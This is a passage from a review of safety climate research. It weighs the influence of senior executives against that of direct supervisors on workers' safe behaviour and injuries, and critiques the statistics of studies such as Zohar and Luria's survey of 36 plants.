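If executives worked only through supervisors, we would expect the supervisor's scores to have the stronger correlations, as they did in the 36 plants (0.38 against 0.20). In this table they are slightly weaker. This is some evidence against a general rule that the nearest boss matters most, but the comparison has problems. Each column combines different studies, and each figure in the last row comes from only three. "Management" may include site managers as well as senior executives. In studies of individual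 perceptions, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents were self-reports, so the worker's general mood could have raised the correlations in both columns. Christian and colleagues found no clear sign that self-reports inflated correlations, though they had few other measures to compare them with.

### Whether climate comes before injuries

Christian and colleagues fitted a model to individual-level data in which safety climate affects motivation and knowledge, these affect behaviour, and behaviour affects accidents. The estimated effect of climate was 0.33 on behaviour but only −0.10 on accidents and injuries, presumably because injuries also depend on luck and physical hazards. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed people over time, so most of the evidence cannot show whether climate or the outcomes came first.

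In Heritage's two years of data on 49 work groups, groups whose supervisors scored one point higher on a six-point scale in the first year had about 45% fewer near misses in the second. The 95% confidence interval ranged from almost no reduction to 69%. Of the scale's four parts, communication, which included recognizing and rewarding good safety performance, was the strongest predictor. This is consistent with the argument about praise, although the differences between the parts could be due to chance. The supervisor score did not significantly predict injuries, which were much rarer than near misses.

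For managers, the corresponding correlation with the following year's near misses was −0.42, which was not significant. Heritage had only nine facilities for this comparison, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship, so the result does not show that managers matter less than supervisors. The analysis of supervisors did not adjust for first-year near misses, so groups that already had many may simply have continued to have them.

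Injuries may also worsen safety climate by lowering a group's opinion of its managers. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues pooled studies of injuries from before the climate survey separately from studies of injuries after it. Averaged climate scores had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones.

Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. The researchers call the difference very small, and it could easily be chance, since the two estimates rest on only ten and eleven samples. A correlation between climate and past injuries is therefore poor evidence that a better climate would have prevented them. Studies that counted injuries for longer after measuring climate tended to find weaker correlations, perhaps because the climate had since changed.

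Beus and colleagues' term "organizational safety climate" can also mislead, because it covers any averaged score, including the average of a single work group. The −0.24 therefore isn't an estimate of what executives do. Perceived management commitment, which they report separately, correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22), reversing the order found for organizational climate. This difference could also be chance, but the link with later injuries was among the strongest for any part of climate, and the only one that remained clearly negative after they allowed for real differences between studies. Workers' views of management, at whatever level, therefore predict future injuries to some extent.

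## Why supervisors can depart from company policy

In the 36 plants that Zohar and Luria surveyed, roughly 70 to 75% of the variation in how groups rated their supervisors was between groups with the same executives. Supervisors under the same policies evidently acted quite differently, so the policies must have allowed them some discretion.

### Where the discretion comes from

Written procedures rarely cover every situation, because people, machines and surroundings combine in more ways than anyone can write rules for. At the invented plant, workers must cut the power before clearing a jam. Whoever wrote that rule probably didn't think about a crooked box that needs only a nudge, so the supervisor has to decide whether it counts as a jam.

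Instructions can also conflict. If the plant manager wants an order on the truck by six, and a safety rule requires a shutdown that would delay it until seven, the supervisor can't satisfy both. Zohar and Luria consider this conflict between quantity and quality fundamental to work. If they are right, writing clearer policies would not remove it.

Formal procedures only partly govern a supervisor's personal relations with the group. He may let a machinist with twenty years' experience do things he would never let a new recruit do, or hesitate to enforce an unpopular rule on someone who has just agreed to work on Saturday.

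Supervisors also have their own beliefs about risk and about why accidents happen. A supervisor who blames accidents on clumsiness will see little point in making a careful worker cut the power. Kouabenan, Ngueutsa and Mbaye (2015), in *Safety Climate, Perceived Risk, and Involvement in Safety Management*, asked 63 first-line managers at two French nuclear plants how likely and how serious 17 hazards were for the operators they supervised. Managers who saw more risk reported being more involved in safety management, for example in analysing accidents (a correlation of 0.39). About 84% of the 63 managers had been operators themselves, so their views of the hazards may come as much from experience as from company policy.

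Managers' beliefs probably don't determine their involvement on their own, though. Their involvement correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with how often they felt their operators turned to them about safety. Once Kouabenan and colleagues held this constant, the managers' own view of the risks made almost no difference. Managers who take hazards seriously may encourage operators to speak up, or they may take hazards seriously because operators keep bringing them problems. The data can't show which, because all of these figures come from the managers' own answers to a single questionnaire.

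### Why executives may leave the gap open

Executives don't always want supervisors to follow the written policy. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) draws on research about decoupling, the separation of formal policy from daily practice. Decoupling lets a company satisfy outsiders with a safety-first policy while production carries on much as before.

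A supervisor who waives a rule in such a company departs from the written policy but does roughly what the executives want. Workers who realize this should also give top management a low score. If workers score the supervisor low and top management high, that is better evidence that the supervisor is acting on his own, although they may not know what the executives have told him.

### How small decisions become the real rule

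Workers learn the real rule from their supervisor's repeated decisions. If the line falls behind twice a week and the supervisor waives the power rule each time, a new worker sees it waived about eight times in the first month.

Workers may take a different message from a supervisor than the one he intended. Zohar and Polachek distinguish the expectations that supervisors send from those that workers receive, and argue that only the received ones affect climate. For example, a supervisor might talk about the backlog for ten minutes, end with a reminder to work safely, and think he has covered both subjects. But his workers have heard only one general remark about safety, with no mention of which precaution matters for the job, so they will probably conclude that output comes first.

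Daily conversations give workers many chances to check whether a declared priority is followed in practice. They also need to be frequent because a climate has to be shared. If the supervisor rarely discusses the work with anyone, each worker judges from a different small set of incidents, and the group may never reach a common view.

In Zohar and Luria's 2004 army study, the share of conflicts that leaders resolved in favour of safety predicted climate level, and the leaders' consistency predicted climate strength. The researchers used leaders' scripts, their routines for handling familiar kinds of situations, as a stand-in for what they did in the field.

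Suppose three leaders each face ten conflicts between safety and another goal. The first chooses safety nine times, the second chooses it once, and the third chooses it five times with no obvious pattern. The first leader's soldiers should agree that safety ranks high, and the second's should agree that it ranks low. The third leader's soldiers will probably disagree with one another, because their views depend on which decisions they saw.

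The example also shows that share and consistency overlap, since any leader who nearly always makes the same choice is consistent. If uniformly lax supervisors were as common as uniformly strict ones, members should agree with each other about as much in low-scoring groups as in high-scoring ones. In the 2005 plants, however, higher-scoring work groups tended to show more agreement, with a correlation of 0.32 between climate level and climate strength. This may mean that poorly rated supervisors were more often erratic than uniformly lax, although scores near the top of a five-point scale also leave less room for disagreement.

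In the army units, climate explained part of the relationship between leaders' scripts and injuries over the following six months. The scripts mattered less under transformational leaders, who motivate people through example and individual attention. Zohar and Luria attribute this to closer relationships. Soldiers who know their leader well can judge him by more than how he settled the last few conflicts.

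### What narrows supervisors' discretion

If groups differ because supervisors have discretion, groups whose supervisors have less discretion should follow company policy more closely. Zohar and Luria tested this by measuring formalization, the extent to which detailed written procedures govern the work. Workers rated five statements, including "My work must be done according to very detailed procedures" and "There is only one way to do my work".

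Zohar and Luria then estimated how formalization and the workers' views of top management predicted each group's view of its supervisor. The interaction rows below show whether formalization strengthens the link between these two views.

| Outcome | Predictor | Coefficient | F statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level climate | Organization-level climate | 0.86 | 51.67 |
| | Formalization | 0.29 | 17.49 |
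| | Interaction of the two | 0.27 | 4.69 |
| Group climate strength | Organization climate strength | 0.66 | 11.66 |
| | Formalization | 0.32 | 0.86 (not significant) |
| | Interaction of the two | 0.28 | 3.80 |

Groups rated their supervisors 0.86 points higher, on average, for each additional point that top management scored. This link was stronger where formalization was higher (interaction of 0.27). If 0.86 applies to a group with average formalization, the increase is about 0.68 points for a group one standard deviation below average and 1.04 for a group one standard deviation above. Adding the interaction raised the variance explained only from 22% to 25%.

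The five statements cover both repetitive work and written procedures, so the results can't show which one limits discretion. A company that wrote more procedures for varied, unpredictable work might not see the same effect. Formalized groups also gave their supervisors higher scores in general. Zohar and Luria suggest that departures from safety rules are easier to notice where procedures are detailed.

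Groups agreed more about their supervisor at plants where workers agreed more about top management. Zohar and Luria expected this, because executives who set consistent priorities give supervisors a consistent pattern to follow. They also report that formalization strengthened this link, but the evidence is thin. They mark the result as significant, but its F of 3.80 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold (about 3.87), and the standard error they print for the coefficient doesn't match the F value.

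The remaining tests concern climate variability, or how much the groups in one plant differ from each other. Variability was lower where workers agreed about top management (a correlation of −0.19) and where work was more formalized (−0.24), and lowest where both were true. Zohar and Luria argue that in such plants, colleagues and superiors can easily spot a supervisor who deviates and pressure him to conform.

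Zohar and Luria report both correlations as significant at the 1% level. But with only 36 plants, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant even at the 5% level, so either could be due to chance. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Workers may judge executives partly by the supervisor those executives appointed, in which case differences between supervisors would cause disagreement about top management.

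Even at face value, these effects are modest, and Zohar and Luria describe them as smaller than the 0.41 correlation between climate levels. Variability averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so a plant one standard deviation above average in formalization would have a variability of about 0.55, and most of the difference between its supervisors would remain. However, the plants were fairly alike in formalization, averaging 3.81 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A sample that included loosely organized workplaces might show a larger effect.

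### Groups that score above their executives

Supervisors' discretion can also make a group safer than company policy requires. Zohar and Luria report that 84.2% of the groups whose safety climate differed from the organization's by at least one standard deviation had a higher climate, not a lower one. They suggest that executives tolerate supervisors who are stricter about safety than policy requires more readily than supervisors who favour speed, but that this tolerance may end when the extra safety reduces output too much or causes too many missed deadlines.

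The figure is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. On average, supervisors scored 3.37 and top management 3.69, so groups should fall below their organization more often than above it. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the published means, standard deviations and correlation imply that only about 17% of the deviating groups would be above. The reported result is close to the reverse, with most of the deviating groups above their organization.

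Zohar and Luria don't explain how they calculated the deviations or say how many groups deviated. Converting both scales to standard scores would remove the gap between the averages, but then about half of the deviating groups should be above. A reversed sign would produce roughly 84%, and so might a method they didn't describe.

Even if the figure is right, a higher supervisor score would be weak evidence of a more committed supervisor, because the two scales use different questions. But the tougher wording of the supervisor scale should lower supervisors' scores, so it can't explain why the supervisor score was higher in so many groups.

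Workers may also rate supervisors generously because they like them. *How is safety climate formed* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies and found that, of the three kinds of antecedents it compared, interpersonal interactions were the most strongly related to safety climate. Good relations could improve safety itself or only the ratings. But if workers generally favoured the boss they knew, supervisors should have outscored top management on average, and they did not. Liking might still explain why particular groups stand out.

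The choice of plants could also affect the results. Executives who agree to a safety survey may be unusually quick to correct supervisors who cut corners, which would leave few groups far below the organization's score.

Supervisors may also have their own reasons to be stricter than policy requires. They work next to the people who would get hurt, and may protect them whether or not executives approve. Zohar and Luria found in *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers* that some leaders appear to offset a poor company climate. To test whether executives tolerate one kind of departure more than the other, researchers would have to compare how executives treat supervisors who stop the line too often and those who waive the rules. Zohar and Luria had no such data, so the 84.2% figure is too uncertain to support a general claim about executives.

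### The supervisor's own boss

A supervisor's decisions also depend on what their immediate superior wants. *The effects of leadership dimensions, safety climate, and assigned priorities* (Zohar, 2002) studied this in 42 work groups, measuring leadership first and injuries afterwards. Zohar split each group's members into separate samples for the analysis, which reduces same-respondent bias.

Zohar compared several leadership styles and found that groups' injury rates varied with how transformational or constructive their supervisors were. Constructive supervisors set goals and reward people who meet them. Corrective leadership, which means watching for errors and stepping in, predicted injuries only indirectly and under certain conditions.

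One of those conditions was how highly the supervisor's superior prioritized safety. According to Zohar and Luria's later summary, group climate varied widely with the superior's expectations when supervisors relied on rewards and correction or avoided leading at all, but not when they were highly transformational.

This makes sense if a leadership style determines how supervisors manage but not which goals they pursue. A supervisor who mainly corrects errors has to choose which errors to look for. If his boss asks every afternoon about scrap and late orders, he will look for waste and delay. If his boss asks about bypassed machine guards instead, the same checking could make the group safer. So some choices that appear to be the supervisor's own reflect his boss's priorities.

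Kouabenan and colleagues' nuclear managers provide a rough comparison between the immediate boss and top management. Their involvement in safety correlated at 0.62 with encouragement from their immediate superior and at 0.30 with top management's attitude to safety. The two predictors correlated at 0.45 with each other. From these figures, the effect of top management at equal encouragement from the immediate boss is

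(0.30 − 0.62 × 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.03

which is practically nothing. This is what we would expect if top management influenced these managers through the person they reported to. The questionnaire probably exaggerates the immediate boss's importance, however. Some items about "involvement" asked whether superiors involved the manager in prevention, which is close to asking again about encouragement.

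*Role modeling of safety-leadership behaviors in the construction industry* offers better evidence about timing because it found that site managers' leadership predicted how their supervisors led about four months later, both in general and on safety. The researchers suggest that supervisors copy their managers. Supervisors could also be responding to what their managers reward, as in Zohar's explanation. Either process would pass a middle manager's priorities down to workers.

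Middle managers can also influence what executives learn. Bhattacharya and Tang's *Middle managers’ role in safeguarding OHS* examined senior officers on merchant ships, who rank between company management and the ordinary crew. Insecure jobs and a steep hierarchy made it practically impossible for crew members to raise concerns in formal settings. Executives ashore might therefore not find out that practice on board had departed from their policy.

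### What a two-level model misses

Zohar and Luria propose extending their model to every layer of management. Under that extension, supervisors whose immediate superiors care more about safety would apply the procedures more diligently, while still using some discretion.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of management layers could matter. Assume that each layer's priorities correlate at 0.45 with those of the layer directly above, and that each layer influences only the one directly below. Executives' and supervisors' priorities would then correlate at 0.45 in a company with no middle managers, at 0.20 with one layer of them (0.45²) and at 0.09 with two (0.45³). Real executives can bypass the chain by speaking to supervisors or changing their pay, so the correlation need not fall this much. But Zohar and Luria's plants were small or medium-sized, so their results may overstate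 how closely supervisors follow executives in companies with more layers.

A two-level survey, which asks only about top management and direct supervisors, can also lead a company to blame supervisors for a problem caused by their manager. Suppose the invented plant has two production managers, each in charge of five supervisors. One presses the supervisors for output, while the other backs them when they stop the line. Workers under the first manager will give their supervisors low scores, and the results would make it look as if the department just happened to have five lax supervisors. Replacing them would achieve little if the same manager stayed and kept pressing for output.

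Researchers could detect this by grouping the survey results by middle manager. Zohar and Luria also point out that workers often know their supervisor's boss and could rate that person too, which would give three levels of climate. An earlier field study, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), included middle managers in the intervention by giving section managers the same weekly feedback that their supervisors received.

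## What happens when executives and supervisors send different signals

At the invented plant, executives stopped production for a week to fit machine guards, yet the lax supervisor still tells his group to clear jams with the power on when the line falls behind. His workers might do as he says, cut the power anyway because they believe the company would back them, or conclude that the guards were for show. The mediation results from the 36 plants don't show which reaction is most common, because they concern how executives' priorities reach workers through supervisors, and this supervisor has not passed them on.

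### An equation for mixed signals

Researchers can study such cases with a moderation model, in which one factor changes the strength of another factor's effect:

behaviour = b0 + b1·O + b2·G + b3·O·G

O is organization-level climate and G is group-level climate, both measured as differences from the average, so zero means an average score. A one-point increase in O changes behaviour by b1 + b3·G, and a one-point increase in G changes it by b2 + b3·O.

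If b3 is zero, the two effects add up, and a better supervisor makes the same difference however committed executives are to safety. If b3 is positive, each level amplifies the other, so a better supervisor makes more difference under committed executives. If b3 is negative, each level compensates for the other, and a better supervisor makes the most difference where executives care little about safety.

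The percentages of safe behaviour below are invented. They are based on b0 = 60 and b1 = b2 = 5, with "committed" meaning one standard deviation above average and "lax" meaning one standard deviation below.

| Executives | Supervisor | Adding (b3 = 0) | Amplification (b3 = 3) | Compensation (b3 = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Committed | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Committed | Lax | 60 | 57 | 63 |
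| Lax | Committed | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| Lax | Lax | 50 | 53 | 47 |

With amplification, for example, a lax supervisor under committed executives gives a score of 60 + 5 − 5 − 3 = 57. Replacing that supervisor with a committed one would add 16 points, but the same replacement under lax executives would add only 4. With compensation, it would add 4 points under committed executives and 16 under lax ones. Someone with the budget to train supervisors at only one of two such companies would therefore want to know the sign of b3.

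In the table, groups with mixed signals always fall between the groups with consistent ones, but a different b3 could change that. If b3 were 7, the figure for groups with a lax supervisor would be 53% under committed executives and 57% under lax ones. The executives' commitment would then have backfired, perhaps because the contradiction made workers cynical.

### Evidence that one level can make up for the other

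The largest study, *Individual Employee's Perceptions of "Group-level Safety Climate"* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2017), surveyed 8,095 truck drivers, who mostly work alone, at eight US trucking companies. The average response rate was 44.8%. Drivers' ratings of top management and of their supervisor predicted safe driving equally well. When either rating was low, the other was more strongly related to safe driving, so the interaction coefficient, b3, was negative.

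The two ratings correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.57 among the construction professionals that Cheung and colleagues surveyed. The survey questions may partly explain the higher correlation. *Development and validation of safety climate scales for lone work*, which presents a questionnaire for truck drivers, treats the company's promotion of supervisory care as part of organization-level climate. On a scale like that, a driver with an attentive supervisor would probably rate top management higher too.

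With a correlation this high, few drivers see a real contradiction between the two levels. If the ratings were normally distributed, they would differ by at least one standard deviation for about 13% of drivers. Only one or two of the 8,095 drivers would rate one level at least a standard deviation above average and the other at least a standard deviation below. Real ratings rarely follow a normal distribution exactly, and Huang and colleagues did find notable gaps for some drivers. But the study is much better evidence about mild disagreement between levels than about a supervisor who openly defies company policy.

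Compensation is also hard to distinguish from diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues found that drivers' ratings of top management and of their supervisor both had curved relationships with safe driving. Suppose the curves flatten at the top because drivers who are already careful can't improve much. Drivers who rate their supervisor highly usually rate top management highly too, so most of them would be on the flat part of both curves. Top management would then seem to matter less under good supervisors, even if neither level made up for the other.

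Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, studied a different outcome, the accidents that employees fail to report. The study surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organizations, which allowed comparisons between companies as well as between individual opinions. Employees left fewer accidents unreported if their supervisor enforced safety, but enforcement made less difference in organizations with a good safety climate. A good company climate seems to have made up for some of what lax supervisors failed to do, although it predicted underreporting less consistently than enforcement did.

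In *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers*, Zohar and Luria found that the supervisors who offset a poor company climate were transformational, meaning they led by example and gave people individual attention. Their groups had a better climate than the company as a whole. Where employees disagreed about the company's priorities, members of these groups agreed more closely with one another.

This result is often a natural companion to the truck-driver study, but it concerns group climate and not behaviour. It fits a different equation, where L is transformational leadership:

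G = c0 + c1·O + c2·L + c3·O·L

A negative c3 means that group climate depends less on company climate under a transformational supervisor, but it does not determine the sign of b3. Such a supervisor could keep the group's climate high under lax executives, and that climate could still improve behaviour less than it would under committed executives.

Supervisors' views of the company's priorities were more closely related to their group members' views when the supervisors were transformational, so these supervisors did not seem to protect their groups by hiding what the company wanted. Workers can apparently know that executives rank safety low and still see that their supervisor ranks it high.

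### Evidence that the levels amplify each other

Peker, Doğru and Meşe (2022), in *Role of Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety*, surveyed 389 production workers at a Turkish domestic appliance factory. The workers rated top management on Zohar and Luria's sixteen items and rated their supervisor's behavioural integrity for safety, meaning how well the supervisor's words about safety match their actions. One item on supervisors was "Regarding safety, my supervisor delivers the consequences he/she describes".

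Peker and colleagues expected top management's commitment to motivate workers more when supervisors kept their word. When supervisors don't, workers have to make sense of two conflicting messages and may start to doubt that the company is sincere. As expected, top management's commitment was more strongly associated with motivation when supervisors kept their word (interaction coefficient = 0.125, p = 0.024). Motivation in turn predicted compliance (following safety rules) and participation (voluntary effort to make the workplace safer).

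| Effect of top-management climate | Supervisor's integrity one standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| On motivation | 0.297 | 0.547 |
| On compliance, through motivation | 0.141 | 0.260 |
| On compliance, in total | 0.441 | 0.560 |
| On participation, through motivation | 0.122 | 0.225 |
| On participation, in total | 0.348 | 0.451 |

Top management's effect on motivation was almost twice as strong where supervisors kept their word (0.547) as where they were less likely to (0.297). These figures are the effect at average integrity, 0.422, plus and minus 0.125. Top management's total effect on behaviour was only about 27 to 30% stronger where supervisors kept their word, because most of that effect did not pass through motivation.

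The evidence for this interaction is fairly weak. Peker and colleagues first tested interactions for motivation, compliance and participation together, and the three did not significantly improve the model. They then dropped the interactions for compliance (−0.020) and participation (0.047), which were close to zero, and kept the one for motivation. Its p-value of 0.024 is less convincing because it is the best of three, and a common correction for three tests would require a value below 0.017.

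The study also used a single survey at one factory, so everyone rated the same executives, as at Cheung and colleagues' contractor. The 20 work units hardly differed in motivation, compliance or participation, with ICC(1) values between −0.005 and 0.02. If some supervisors motivated their workers more than others did, we would expect workers in the same unit to be more alike than this. The interaction may therefore reflect how individuals regard their boss more than it reflects differences between bosses.

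### Why the results differ

The studies measured different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues found compensation for safe driving, and Probst found it for unreported accidents. Peker and colleagues found amplification for motivation, but no direct interaction for either kind of behaviour. Workers might care more about a policy when their supervisor keeps his word, but still follow it when he doesn't.

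They also measured different things about supervisors. Group-level climate concerns how committed the supervisor is to safety, while behavioural integrity concerns whether he does what he says. A supervisor who promises to discipline people for bypassing a guard but never does has low behavioural integrity. One who rarely mentions safety or acts on it has low commitment, but he has broken fewer promises, so he may give workers less reason to question the company's sincerity.

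How often workers see their supervisor could also matter. Truck drivers spend most of the day away from their supervisor, so they may judge both executives and supervisors largely by company equipment and delivery schedules. Factory workers see their supervisor every shift and will quickly notice a broken promise. This difference might explain why Huang and colleagues found compensation and Peker and colleagues found amplification, but neither study compared workers who see their supervisor often with workers who rarely do. Probst found compensation across 33 organizations, so working away from a supervisor is unlikely to fully explain it.

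The choice of scale can change the sign of b3 even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose 40% of acts are unsafe when executives and supervisors are both lax, and commitment at either level halves that figure. Unsafe acts fall to 20% with commitment at one level and to 10% with commitment at both, so safe behaviour rises from 60% to 80% and then to 90%. The second gain is half as large as the first, which makes b3 negative, even though commitment at each level halves unsafe acts regardless of what the other level does.

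Self-reports can have a similar effect if most people score near the top. In the Turkish factory, compliance averaged 4.60 out of 5. Workers who already gave themselves a 5 could not report improvement, which may have hidden amplification in behaviour. Workers sealed their questionnaires in envelopes, but the factory's health and safety managers collected them, and this may have encouraged favourable answers.

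Using observers would avoid some of these problems. Zohar and Luria had observers' records and separate scores for both levels, but they used them to test mediation. A good test of b3 would also need scores averaged within each group, since an individual's rating partly reflects a personal relationship with the boss. It would need many groups too, because noise affects the product O·G more than either score. If two unrelated scores each have a reliability of 0.7, their product has a reliability of only about 0.49.

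### When a supervisor contradicts a strong policy

We can use the correlations from the 36 plants to make a rough prediction for the lax supervisor's group, if we assume that the effects add. In standardized units, executives had a direct effect of about 0.05 on safe behaviour and supervisors had an effect of about 0.36. A group whose executives score one standard deviation above average and whose supervisor scores one below would therefore be 0.31 standard deviations below average. That is about 62% safe behaviour, compared with an average of 66%. With the same executives and an equally committed supervisor, the group would be at about 71%.

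The results for truck drivers suggest a milder outcome. Both ratings predicted safe driving equally well, so a strong policy and a lax supervisor would roughly cancel out, and compensation would leave the driver slightly safer than average. For workers who see their supervisor every day, the prediction from the plants is probably the better guide, because observers recorded the behaviour there. However, the executives' direct effect in the plants was uncertain, and a strong policy could help such a group noticeably more than 0.05 implies.

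*Promoting Safety Compliance and Citizenship Behaviors (2026)* also supports a direct effect of top management on workers' behaviour, though its evidence is self-reported. It uses a 2012 survey of 728 workers at a tobacco-processing plant in Russia, where each team reported to a single supervisor. Workers who rated top management higher reported more compliance and more voluntary acts such as warning colleagues. Ratings of the supervisor explained only part of each relationship, so among workers who rated their supervisors equally, those who rated top management higher still tended to report safer behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the two ratings interacted.

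Little evidence suggests that a strong policy backfires when a supervisor ignores it. Peker and colleagues' estimates imply that top management's effect on motivation would reach zero only for a supervisor whose integrity was about 3.4 standard deviations below average. Hardly any supervisors are that far below average, and the linear relationship the estimates assume might not hold at that extreme.

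A contradiction may do more harm the longer it lasts, because workers can change their minds about the executives. In the first month, the lax supervisor's group may assume that the executives don't know about the jams. If nobody has corrected him after a year, they may decide that the executives don't care. The supervisor would then have lowered O as well as G. A survey would record low scores for both levels, and the group would no longer look like a case of mixed signals.

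### Production pressure across the company

Supervisors who seem to contradict the executives are sometimes passing on the executives' own mixed signals. Safety+Health's *Team players*, an article for safety professionals, reports that supervisors who put safety behind production and quality are often getting mixed signals. One expert it quotes describes supervisors who hear that safety is number one when production really is. Executives can send both signals sincerely. At the invented plant, they might pay for machine guards in March and accept a large rush order in April.

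In *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,375 employees at 33 small and medium-sized organizations. They measured safety climate separately from production pressure climate, the shared perception that the organization pursues output at the expense of safety. One item was "The main focus of this organization is on production—Everything else is secondary". The organizations' scores on the two climates correlated at −0.13, which was not statistically significant, so a company with a good safety climate could also have high production pressure.

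Employees reported how often they took risks, such as ignoring safety regulations, on a scale from 1 to 5. They took more risks in organizations with higher production pressure (a coefficient of 0.439) and fewer in those with a better safety climate (−0.306). A good safety climate also weakened the effect of pressure on risk-taking (an interaction coefficient of −0.324).

The coefficients imply that raising production pressure by one standard deviation would increase risky behaviour by about 0.12 points in an organization whose safety climate was one standard deviation above average, and by about 0.43 points in one whose safety climate was one standard deviation below. Pressure also strengthened the link between workload and risky behaviour. An extra point of workload went with 0.47 points more risky behaviour where production pressure was one standard deviation above average, and 0.20 points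 more where it was one standard deviation below.

The interaction is less certain than its printed standard error of 0.036 implies. That figure would put the estimate nine standard errors from zero, but adding the interaction improved the model only modestly (p of about 0.01). The modest improvement is more plausible with a sample of 33 organizations. Employees also agreed much less about production pressure than about safety climate (average rwg values of 0.57 and 0.93), so some may have experienced far more pressure than their company's average.

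Ghezzi and colleagues did not measure work groups, so they could not tell whether supervisors passed the pressure on or protected people from it. But pressure can make supervisors look different even if they make the same choices. Suppose two supervisors each waive a safety rule half the times it would delay an order. If the rule would delay an order twice a week at one plant and six times a week at the other, the first group sees one waiver a week and the second sees three. The second group will probably give its supervisor a lower score, though the difference comes from how often orders conflict with the rule.

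## What senior executives influence themselves

The mediation results from the 36 plants concern executives' influence through supervisors, but executives also make decisions that supervisors can't, such as which machines the plant buys and how many people work each shift. When executives accept a large rush order, they change the working day of every group in the plant before any supervisor makes a decision. Decisions like these can cause or prevent injuries even if every supervisor carries on as before.

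### Decisions that no supervisor can make

At the hypothetical plant, a supervisor can insist that workers cut the power before clearing a jam, but he can't buy a machine that jams less often or install an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens the guard. He can ask for another worker on the late shift, but someone above him decides whether to hire one. If the executives have promised customers more than the line can safely produce, he can only choose between bending a rule and delivering late.

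The people above supervisors also affect safety through the promotion rules they set and the supervisors they appoint. If a plant manager promoted a lax supervisor for his output figures and has kept him in the job since, the manager is partly to blame for the group's habits.

Several items on Zohar and Luria's top-management scale cover decisions of this kind, including those about equipment, production schedules and promotions. In *Leading to Safety*, a report for the Canadian organization WorkSafe Saskatchewan, Tucker (2016) had senior managers rate their chief executive on ten such items. One was whether the chief executive "gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job".

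### The engineering audits

The senior safety inspector who rated behaviour at the 36 plants also audited how well each plant controlled its hazards. The inspector covered 14 engineering-related points, including noise, fire and toxic substances, and gave each plant a score from 1 (poor) to 10 (excellent). The average was 6.87. Zohar and Luria reason that controlling these hazards depends on the procedures top management puts in place.

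| Correlation | Organization-level climate | Group-level climate |
|---|---|---|
| With hazard control (inspector's audit) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| With safe behaviour (observers' records) | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The formula that gave executives a direct effect of only 0.05 on behaviour gives a very different result for hazards:

executives, at equal group-level climate = (0.46 − 0.41 × 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.45

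supervisors, at equal organization-level climate = (0.20 − 0.41 × 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.01

This is the best evidence from the 36 plants that executives influence safety without going through supervisors. Workers' moods can't explain it, because an inspector supplied the audit scores.

However, the gap between 0.46 and 0.20 is partly an artefact. Most of the variation in group-level climate is between groups in the same plant, but each plant has only one audit score, which can't reflect those differences. If we averaged group-level climate over each plant, its correlation with the audits would rise to about 0.4, but the two climate scores would then correlate with each other at about 0.8, making them hard to separate. In a regression on both scores, the coefficient would still be larger for executives, at about 0.4 compared with less than 0.1 for group-level climate, but with only 36 plants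 each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way.

The top-management scale also includes questions about safety equipment and inspections. Workers who see good machine guards will give executives a higher score, so some correlation with the audits is almost guaranteed. That correlation shows that workers notice what executives provide, but not that executives who care more about safety in general provide more.

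Plants with more formalized work also had better audits (a correlation of 0.42) and higher organization-level climate (0.58). After adjusting for formalization, the association between organization-level climate and the audits falls from 0.46 to about 0.33. This adjustment may remove some of the executives' own influence, since they are responsible for many of the procedures. Zohar and Luria also assumed, without testing it, that supervisors have little control over engineering hazards, but a supervisor who reports a worn machine guard every week may well get it replaced.

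### What a study of behaviour leaves out

Injuries depend on more than how carefully people work:

injuries = dangerous tasks × share done unsafely × chance of injury each time

Suppose a line jams 1,000 times a month, workers clear 34% of the jams unsafely, and one in 1,000 unsafe clearances injures someone. That makes about four injuries a year. The executives then buy a better feeder, which halves the number of jams, and install interlocks, which cut the injury rate to one in 5,000 unsafe clearances. Injuries fall by 90%, to about one every two and a half years.

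A study that measured only behaviour would miss the executives' contribution, because an observer with a checklist would record 66% safe behaviour both before and after the change. Supervisors would have to raise that figure to about 97% to prevent as many injuries without new equipment.

Adjusting for danger can also hide senior executives' influence. Holding Zohar and Luria's risk rating constant makes the comparison between workers fairer, but it treats each plant's technology as given, when executives usually choose or approve it.

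If executives mainly affect working conditions and supervisors mainly affect behaviour, executives should look more important in studies of injuries than in studies of behaviour. The meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues fits this prediction, because accidents were the only outcome for which management commitment had a clearly stronger correlation than supervisor support.

*Relative Influence of Senior Managers, Direct Supervisors, and Coworkers on Employee Injuries* (2023) compared support from all three groups. Among 307 railway maintenance workers, only senior managers' support was significantly related to fewer injuries after controlling for support from the other two groups. In a second sample of 123 railway workers, coworkers' support best predicted compliance with safety rules, while support from coworkers and supervisors was equally important for voluntary safety efforts. But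 no group was consistently the best predictor of injuries across the study's samples, so the finding about senior managers may not apply elsewhere.

The evidence for executive influence is weaker among US firefighters. In the first survey wave of *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, which covered 17,627 people in 275 fire departments, each extra point of supervisor support was associated with 5% lower odds of an injury in the past year, compared with only 2% for management commitment. In the second wave, management commitment did predict fewer injuries among volunteers, by 10% per point. A point may not mean the same on both scales, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Fire chiefs also can't remove the danger from a burning building, so safety may depend more on the officer at the scene.

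### From the chief executive to injuries

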